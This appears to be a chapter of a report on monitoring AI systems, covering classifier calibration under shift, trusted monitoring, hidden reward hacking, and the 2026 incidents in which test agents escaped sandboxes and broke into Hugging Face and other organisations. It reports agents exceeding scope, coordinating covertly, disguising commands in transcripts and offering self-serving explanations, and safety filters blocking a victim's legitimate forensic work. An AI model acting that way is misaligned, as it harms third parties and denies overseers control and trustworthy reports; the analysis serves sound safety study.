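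The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only about 500 prompts. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 500 points into two groups, even if the groups are random. The linear classifier therefore gave every old prompt a probability close to 1 of being old, and the estimated weights fell towards zero. Leong had set a minimum weight of 0.1 to keep the estimates stable, and all 300 calibration cases ended up at this minimum, which is equivalent to not weighting them at all.

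A standard check would not have revealed the failure. The effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

falls when a few cases dominate the result, so a high value normally looks healthy. For 300 equal weights it is 300, the highest possible value.

Leong confirmed part of this explanation by splitting ordinary prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the linear classifier told the two groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did no better than chance on other prompts. The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, since DeBERTa's embeddings have just as many and did not collapse. With DeBERTa, reweighting raised coverage on paraphrases from 39.5% to 78.5%, against a target of 90%.

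Shrinking the embeddings partly restored coverage for the other classifiers. Leong used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to reduce each embedding to 32 numbers. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, coverage collapsed again for both.

It is unclear how useful this recovery would be in practice. Leong measured it only on the jailbreaks, and did not record how often the prediction sets contained both "harmful" and "harmless". A set with both labels always covers the correct answer but doesn't help the operator decide. In addition, all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, and weighting by inputs is not designed to correct that kind of change.

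### Detecting a shift and adapting to it

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and adaptation in a betting test. For each new case, the test computes a p-value, the share of cases with a prediction error at least as large. The p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common if errors have grown. One possible bet starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each case. If p stays near 0.1, the wealth passes 100 after 14 cases.

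A plain version of this test also raises alarms about harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of software that predicts sepsis in a hospital whose patients become younger. Young people have a lower and more predictable risk, so the predictions stay reliable, but the p-values are no longer evenly spread.

WATCH therefore runs another betting test on the inputs alone. When this input test detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the old cases. From then on, the main test bets against the claim that the inputs have changed as estimated and that the relation between inputs and answers is the same as before. The two tests together help to diagnose the change:

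- If only the input test reacts, the shift is mild and WATCH has adapted to it.
- If both react, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting, for example because the patients are far older than those in the training data.
- If only the main test reacts, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed, for example because a new microbe is especially dangerous to children.

The main test also checks the weights, because part of the claim it tests is that they are accurate. A failed reweighting like Leong's should therefore tend to trigger an alarm.

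In an experiment on American medical spending data, coverage stayed above its 90% target after a mild shift. The plain test still raised an alarm, while WATCH raised none and produced narrower prediction intervals. When the relation between inputs and answers changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 cases on average. A method that directly tracks the rate of missed answers took 537 cases, with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

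Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, after a review with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 exposed a missing condition. The condition is that new data may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. The correction does not affect the experiments.

WATCH, like the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, needs the correct answer for every case. A hospital usually learns these answers, but the operator of a safety classifier rarely does.

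### Finding out what changed

No test on a classifier's scores alone can detect a drop in accuracy that leaves the scores unchanged. Such a drop can happen when a new law makes a once harmless request harmful.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tries to estimate a classifier's accuracy without new labels. Sandoval and Topcu train small probes on the classifier's internal state to predict whether each verdict is wrong, with separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. They then use CUSUM tests to detect a rise in likely errors. Counting blocked conversations would be less useful, because harm that the classifier misses doesn't change the count.

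Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm with ten kinds of harm left out of the probes' training data, in ten runs each, and it went off in all 100 runs. By then, the new material made up 11.5% of traffic in the median run, which would be 115,000 conversations a day at the company. After each alarm, they labelled fresh cases and retrained the probes. With a limited labelling budget, this restored the earlier performance, within set tolerances, in 79 of the 100 runs. The method can still miss a fall in accuracy that does not change the estimates it monitors.

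An alarm can also go off because the scorer has changed, even if the traffic has not. This is a particular risk when a company uses another provider's language model to score conversations, since the provider may update the model without notice. Li's remedy is to have the scorer regularly re-rate a fixed set of examples with human labels. New traffic can't affect these examples, so any change in the gap between the scores and the human labels must come from the scorer. One group of betting tests is run on the traffic and another on the fixed set.

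When Li replaced one Gemini model with another, the method correctly identified the scorer as the source of the change in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The second case is harder because the stricter scores also set off the traffic alarm. The scorer therefore has to rate the fixed examples often enough for their alarm to go off in time.

### Missing scores that look like real ones

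A monitor can also fail to produce a score. Leong asked language models to rate the danger of prompts from 0 to 1, with replies capped at 16 tokens. A number fits easily within that cap, but reasoning models first write hidden reasoning, which counts towards it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used all 16 tokens on reasoning and returned an empty reply to each of 100 prompts. With a cap of 500 tokens, they each gave valid scores to at least 99 of the 100 prompts and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

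Leong's software read an empty reply as 1.0, the most dangerous rating. In an early comparison, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as highly dangerous, and Leong at first suspected their training. Software with the opposite default would have let every harmful prompt through. The models returned no error message to alert an operator.

Testing the cap on harmless prompts may not reveal the problem. With o3, about 90% of simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a cap of 59 tokens, but harmful prompts needed a cap of about 164 tokens to reach the same rate. In the first round of tests, none of ten harmful prompts got a score at any cap up to 70. The harmful prompts were also longer and ended in an optimised suffix, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. An operator who chose a cap of 60 tokens because it worked on ordinary traffic would get almost no scores for prompts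 like these.

A shift alarm might miss a classifier's failure to return a score. If the software reads an empty reply as 0, it looks like the low scores that harmless prompts usually get. Operators should count missing scores separately, treat each one as a failure of the monitor, and set a rule for whether the conversation may continue.

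## Trusted monitoring, or watching a stronger model with a weaker one

Most of the monitors described so far judge what people ask a model to do. Developers also have to watch models that write code or run experiments for hours with little supervision. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examines the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI start running outside their company's control. Such agents produce far more work than people can read. Asking the strongest model to check itself would prove little, because the developer is unsure about its behaviour.

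Trusted monitoring uses a weaker model to check a stronger model's work. The developer picks a weaker model that is too limited to do serious harm, or that researchers understand well enough to rely on. It scores how suspicious each piece of work is, and people review the highest-scoring share. The weaker model doesn't have to be able to do the work itself, just as an auditor can spot a payment to an unknown account without knowing how to run the business.

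The monitor can read the stronger model's actions, such as its commands and code, or the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Reading the reasoning, called chain-of-thought monitoring, can clarify actions that are ambiguous on their own. If a model deletes a failing test from a program, it may be removing an outdated test or hiding a fault, and the reasoning may reveal which.

### A fixed review budget

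Suppose a developer's strongest model completes 10,000 coding tasks a day and does something harmful in 10 of them. A weaker model scores every task, and people read the 200 tasks with the highest scores. The scores of ordinary tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful tasks follow the same curve, but with a mean of d. A task then needs a score of about 2.05 to reach the reviewers, so

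recall ≈ 1 − Φ(2.05 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Lead of harmful tasks, d | AUROC | Recall | Harmful tasks found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 97% | 9.7 |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 8.3 |
| 2 | 92% | 48% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 76% | 15% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 0.2 |

When the lead shrinks from 3 to 2, the monitor still ranks harmful tasks above ordinary ones 92% of the time, but recall drops by 35 percentage points. With no lead, the reviewers would do just as well picking tasks at random.

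The lead can shrink because the weaker model can no longer interpret the work well enough to detect harm in it. Recall can also fall without any change in the harmful tasks. For example, if the stronger model starts to use legitimate methods that the monitor cannot interpret, and the spread of ordinary scores doubles, a task now needs a score of about 4.1 to reach the reviewers. If harmful tasks score 3 on average, the reviewers now find 13% of them, down from 83%.

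This failure is hard to notice. At the company with a million conversations a day, a badly placed threshold produced so many alerts that the problem was obvious. Here the queue is fixed at 200 tasks a day, so its size doesn't change. The only sign of trouble is that reviewers find one or two harmful tasks a day instead of eight, and they would see the same drop if the model had started behaving better.

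Reviewing some tasks at random would distinguish the two explanations, but slowly. If reviewers used 20 of their daily reviews for random tasks, they would find a harmful one about every 50 days. Planting known harmful tasks is faster. Of 50 planted tasks, about 41 would reach the reviewers if recall were 83%, and about 7 if it were 15%. However, this measures recall only for the kinds of harm that people thought to plant.

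Trusted monitoring therefore depends on four assumptions:

- The gap in capability stays small enough for the monitor to understand what it reads.
- The signal stays informative, so that the actions or written reasoning still differ when the model does something harmful.
- Future misbehaviour resembles the past misbehaviour on which the developer tested the monitor.
- The monitor receives all of the stronger model's activity.

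### Google's accidental penalty

Models in training sometimes learn to get a good grade by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

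Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

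A rough calculation shows what a monitor would have recorded. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, then silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, and hacks that the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Although the model was cheating more, a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly would have recorded a 10% improvement, and a cruder one that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61% improvement.

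The best possible recall for a monitor that reads only the reasoning fell from 89% to 64%, a serious loss, though such a monitor could still have caught most of the hacks. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. The cause is fairly clear, though. Penalizing words teaches a model to avoid them, which it can do without giving up the hacks. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout.

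Google responds by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. This is harder to guarantee than it sounds. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 safety report, notes that Anthropic had also exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

The signal can also weaken if a model is good at shaping its written reasoning on request, an ability that the benchmark CoTControl measures. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this ability than any other current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark did not exist yet. A developer who relied on the model's written reasoning then was assuming, without a test, that the model had little control over it.

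New designs may also move reasoning out of the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This generally means that a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Marcus (2026) argues in *Red Alert* that such techniques may make monitoring difficult or impossible. In support, he cites the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, whose subtitle calls this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity". Whether recurrent depth makes monitoring that hard depends on how much reasoning the model must still write out, which a developer can measure only on the finished model.

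### Safety arguments that expire

Developers often support a claim of low risk by arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. On safeguards, the report considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in the most dangerous case, where the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

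In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

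A sound argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain capabilities may not hold for the next model, even if the developer keeps every safeguard in place.

Reviewers have relied on this argument before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, relying partly on the limited capabilities of one of those models, Claude Opus 4. In its review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A new model has no such record when its developer decides whether to release it. By August 2026, Anthropic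 had raised its own rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out.

It is also getting harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper bound on what the model can do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic as well as on the tests. Models now score so close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests can't distinguish between them.

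The faster models improve, the sooner each verdict goes out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. A safety margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace would last six months at the new one. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, about three months after the date to which its verdict applies, so half of that six-month margin would already have been used up.

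A company can set an early warning threshold below the capability level it considers dangerous, but it has to notice when a model crosses that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over a few months. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale, in which case the margin between the threshold and the dangerous level could disappear from one model to the next.

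In trusted monitoring, the developer trusts the monitor partly because it is weak, so the developer cannot simply replace it with a better model whenever the stronger model improves. If the developer keeps the old monitor, the capability gap between the two models grows and the monitor's recall falls. A more capable monitor would close the gap, but the developer would need another reason to trust it. Better evidence about a model's aims would provide that reason, though Jurkovic and colleagues found that evidence lacking.

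### Unfamiliar misbehaviour and unread transcripts

Anthropic had to conduct a huge search for misbehaviour in the summer of 2026. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

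The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did in a session, in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. This search found three incidents. It also missed a set of transcripts that belonged in the search, and staff discovered them only in August, while assembling material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January. A monitor's recall on transcripts that it never receives is zero, however good it is at reading the others:

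overall recall = share of harmful cases that reach the monitor × recall on those cases

A monitor with 83% recall catches about 75% of all harmful cases if 90% of them reach it, and about 42% if half do. The developer cannot use the monitor's output to determine the share that reaches it, because harmful activity that never reaches the monitor produces no alerts, just like harmless activity.

Gaps in monitoring can last a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological risks that went unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An inventory of every place where a model runs would do more to address such gaps than a better monitor would.

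Misbehaviour can also take a form that an earlier search was not designed to find. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. A search for signs of internet access would help to find incidents like Anthropic's four, where any connection was a mistake. It could not have separated the nine bad runs from the other 34 in AISI's test, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. A monitor would have had to judge whether each action was within the scope of the task.

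Tests before release may also miss behaviour because models can sometimes recognise a test. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR found some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that such recognition had weakened the results. A developer who tunes a monitor on misbehaviour from these tests may then have a poor sample of what the model does in deployment.

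### The developers' case

People could not do this work without automated monitors. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A person who read 100 a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 19,000 years. An automated scan for signs such as public internet addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging, though the search targeted incidents of that kind. Using Claude as the monitor narrows the capability gap between the monitor and the model it watches, but it also makes the result depend on Claude's reliability.

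A monitor with low recall can still be useful if serious harm takes many steps. If each harmful act has a chance r of reaching the reviewers, and the chances are independent, the probability that they see at least one of k acts is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

At a recall of 15%, reviewers would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one of 15 acts if each were detected independently. One discovery could be enough for the developer to stop the model and reread everything it had done. But detections of a single model's acts are unlikely to be independent. If the monitor misses one act because it analyzes that kind of code poorly, it will probably miss the next for the same reason.

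Developers also don't rely on after-the-fact review alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats reversible and irreversible harm separately. It describes sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can block an action, alongside monitors that read transcripts later. A late alarm still lets engineers undo a bad code change, but it comes too late to stop data from being stolen.

Some evidence suggests that current models do not interfere with their monitors. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Marcus, a critic of OpenAI, notes that the company has said better monitoring might have prevented the 2026 Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since tested its reasoning monitors retrospectively on that incident.

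If written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors may be able to read the model's internal activity instead. An activation probe reduces that activity to a score for one kind of harm chosen in advance. Newer tools translate it into text, which could describe a plan that nobody had trained a probe to find. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that this translation is proving tractable and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A penalty on written reasoning, like Google's, would not apply directly to the internal activity these tools read. But a translation can be fluent and wrong, so developers need to test the tools on cases where they already know what the model was doing, with new cases for each new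 model.

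## OpenAI's evaluation safeguards in the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but did not run them on this test. Its staff had also noticed signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and each time they underestimated the problem.

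### A test designed for agents that work alone

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to build a working attack on it. The agent proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have in order to measure its models' full capabilities.

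Safety therefore depended on the test environment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access and no intended contact with other agents. But the sandboxes shared one internal service, which supplied software packages.

This design assumed that the agents would work separately, that the sandboxes would contain whatever they tried, and that the tasks had solutions. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some of them were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent can succeed at an impossible task only by cheating, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up.

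OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the days starting 8 July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Communication makes a rare discovery much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they work alone, about one agent gets out on average. If they share what they learn, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out, and then all 1,200 can use it. A tester who estimated the risk from single agents would expect only about one escape.

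The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered other organisations' systems and parts of OpenAI's research network. Most of the agents had already worked out the hidden text by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

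### How staff read the warnings

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives times for most of the signals.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handle the July incident do not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reports network scanning from the test | On-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
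| 5 July | The shared service has crashed, and responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |

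OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the earlier signals, so the assumptions behind their decisions are partly a matter of inference.

In May, about six weeks before the break-in, a research team saw agents leaving notes for other agents. If agents are separate, each one's sandbox limits what such notes can lead to. The notes become dangerous only when other agents read and answer them. OpenAI had no clear rule for when a research team should report such an observation, and has since promised one.

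By 27 June the responders had traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the shared service both as a message board and as a route into the network. Agents had gained administrator control of that service the day before, but the responders underestimated the danger. A hacking test is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so most alerts about it are harmless, and the responders probably assumed that this one was too. They may also have trusted the sandboxes to hold.

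On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a fault in one service. They blocked the route the agents had used, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. But OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack during the weeks when agents could use the board, and it later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to this model. The repair did not address that tendency. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

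On 10 July agents found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and on 11 July they reached the company's production systems. When Hugging Face announced the break-in five days later, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data there. It evidently assumed that the attacker was someone else, which would have been correct for almost any other customer.

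The decisive alert, which concerned OpenAI's own network, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. Responders began to stop the test at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took administrator control of a group of machines. Responders did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

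### Would the missing monitors have helped?

OpenAI later tested some of its production safeguards on the incident. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

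But some production safeguards would have made the test impossible. Anthropic replayed three of its own incidents through the classifiers that block misuse of its products for hacking. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A filter that stops every run at the start cannot distinguish a run that stays within its limits from one that attacks a third party. Testers need a monitor configured with the targets the test allows.

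Reasoning monitors could have done this job without changing what the test measured. Before the incident, OpenAI ran them on many of its main training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

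A monitor could plausibly have caught the agents in time, because they set up their new message board about 60 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems. With 1,200 agents using the board, a monitor that recognised only 1% of them would have flagged about 12. Many discussed what they were doing quite openly. One wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and then carried on.

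But the claim is about the monitors OpenAI has now, not those it had in July. For its review of the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so good results on this incident may not carry over to the next one. OpenAI also did not give a false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether anyone would have had time to read the crucial alert. METR did not check the claim because OpenAI's account of the incident was outside the scope of its investigation.

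For comparison, Anthropic's replay included a monitor designed mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. It flagged about half of the model's actions in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1% in the one involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and kept only the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%.

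Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input does not always help. In the third incident, the monitor flagged an internal research model, but probably only because the model had noticed and described the harm it was causing. Its actions alone did not trigger an alert. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have covered both cases, but at roughly twice the cost and with more false alarms.

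A monitor that reads transcripts also relies on the transcripts being accurate. METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had learned to run one command while making it look as if they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small.

Reliable paging alone would not have been enough to prevent the breach. Staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it, found the message board and let the test continue. An earlier page in July might have changed the outcome, depending on how its recipients responded.

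### The 30-minute pause rule

Since the incident, OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning, so it could take about an hour from detection to pause.

The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test. On 27 June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop and did not think they had one, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to continue. The rule is especially useful when something unfamiliar happens, because responders can stop the test before they understand it. In July they took more than a day after the decisive alert to connect their own agents with Hugging Face.

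Stopping is cheap for this kind of work. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if

p · H > C

Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and an uncontrolled break-in costs $20 million. A pause is then worthwhile if the probability of a real break-in is above 0.25%, so the rule would break even with 399 false alarms for every real one. Pausing a hospital system or a power station could cost much more, and the same rule might do harm there.

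Staff would probably lose patience long before the 399th false alarm and could start declaring alerts false just before the half hour ran out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in training longer. An operator who adopts a pause rule should therefore check a sample of the dismissed alerts.

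The new rule's effect also depends on what counts as a "false positive". The alert of 27 June was correct, and the responders knew what had caused it. If knowing the cause is enough to clear an alert, the rule would have let the test continue. It would have stopped the test only if staff had to show that the agents were doing nothing outside their permitted task.

On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But that alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its response to alerts from reasoning monitors. OpenAI would need to apply the rule to security-tool alerts as well to get this benefit.

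If nobody answers a page, the activity continues, so the safeguard still fails open. OpenAI is working on a system to end tests automatically when paged staff do not respond. Anthropic uses a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. This avoids the half hour of exposure, but each false alarm ends a legitimate run.

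A pause also works only if staff can find everything they need to stop. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. It is now building tools to halt all tests of a given type, or all tests that use a given model, at once.

OpenAI also needs a similar rule for restarting tests. It paused its hacking tests on 5 July but resumed them two days later, before the people in charge knew that the agents had been working together. Four days after that, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says its new procedures will specify who may approve a restart. These procedures would be stronger if those people had to explain the agents' earlier behaviour as well as repair the software that had allowed it.

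OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for training and evaluations in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This closes the gap that mattered in July. However, the threshold assumes that large groups of weaker models cannot do comparable harm.

### Filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. By then, the attackers had moved through several of its systems over a weekend. To find out what they had done, the company needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and it first tried leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude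 Fable.

These filters assume that somebody who submits working attack code may be planning to use it. This is usually reasonable, but a company under attack has to submit the same code to investigate. A filter that uses only the text of a request must give identical requests the same score, so changing the threshold cannot separate the defender from the attacker. The provider would need to know something about the sender, for example by approving security teams in advance.

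The filters failed closed, which in this incident hindered the victims. The attacking agents were unaffected because OpenAI had switched off the corresponding safeguards for its test. Hugging Face did not know this at the time, but it pointed out that an attacker with an unrestricted model would have the same advantage.

The damage was limited because the failure was obvious and Hugging Face had an alternative. Its staff moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own machines. They finished in hours what they say would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. An organisation without suitable computers or staff would have found this harder. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an attack, and stresses that it is not arguing against safety measures on commercial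 models.

### Anthropic's offline tests that were online

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own hacking tests had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search and stopped all such tests on 23 July. By the next day, it had found the first three of its four incidents among about 141,000 test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic explains that it and Irregular, the company that had built the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access, and each believed the tests were offline.

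Nobody noticed the incidents for months. The earliest of the three found first dated from April, and the fourth, which Anthropic found only in August, had happened in January. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first group of incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It reviewed some risky tests in real time, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Closer monitoring seemed unnecessary because Anthropic believed the tests were offline, though it would have been the easiest way to discover that they weren't. By contrast, OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, which produced at least some alerts. Anthropic's tests already had internet access, so there was no breach at the boundary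 for security tools to detect.

The models' instructions contained the same false belief, and the models often treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic saw this mainly as an operational failure and accepted the models' statements about what they believed. By September, after more tests, Anthropic had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' explanations.

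Anthropic reported milder cases later, in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some cases involved US government agencies' websites. Anthropic says the practical effects were minimal and considers these actions much less serious than the earlier incidents. The cases came from internal use as well as evaluations, so better control of hacking tests alone would not cover them.

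Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that each task can in principle be solved. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if somebody configures the environment wrongly, whereas a false claim may mislead the model.

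An experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 supports this advice. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident in which that model had attacked a real company, and the model acted against the company's website in about 69% of the replays. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly for read-only actions. When the instructions explicitly prohibited access, the model left the site alone every time.

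## Rate limits on accounts, data and trading

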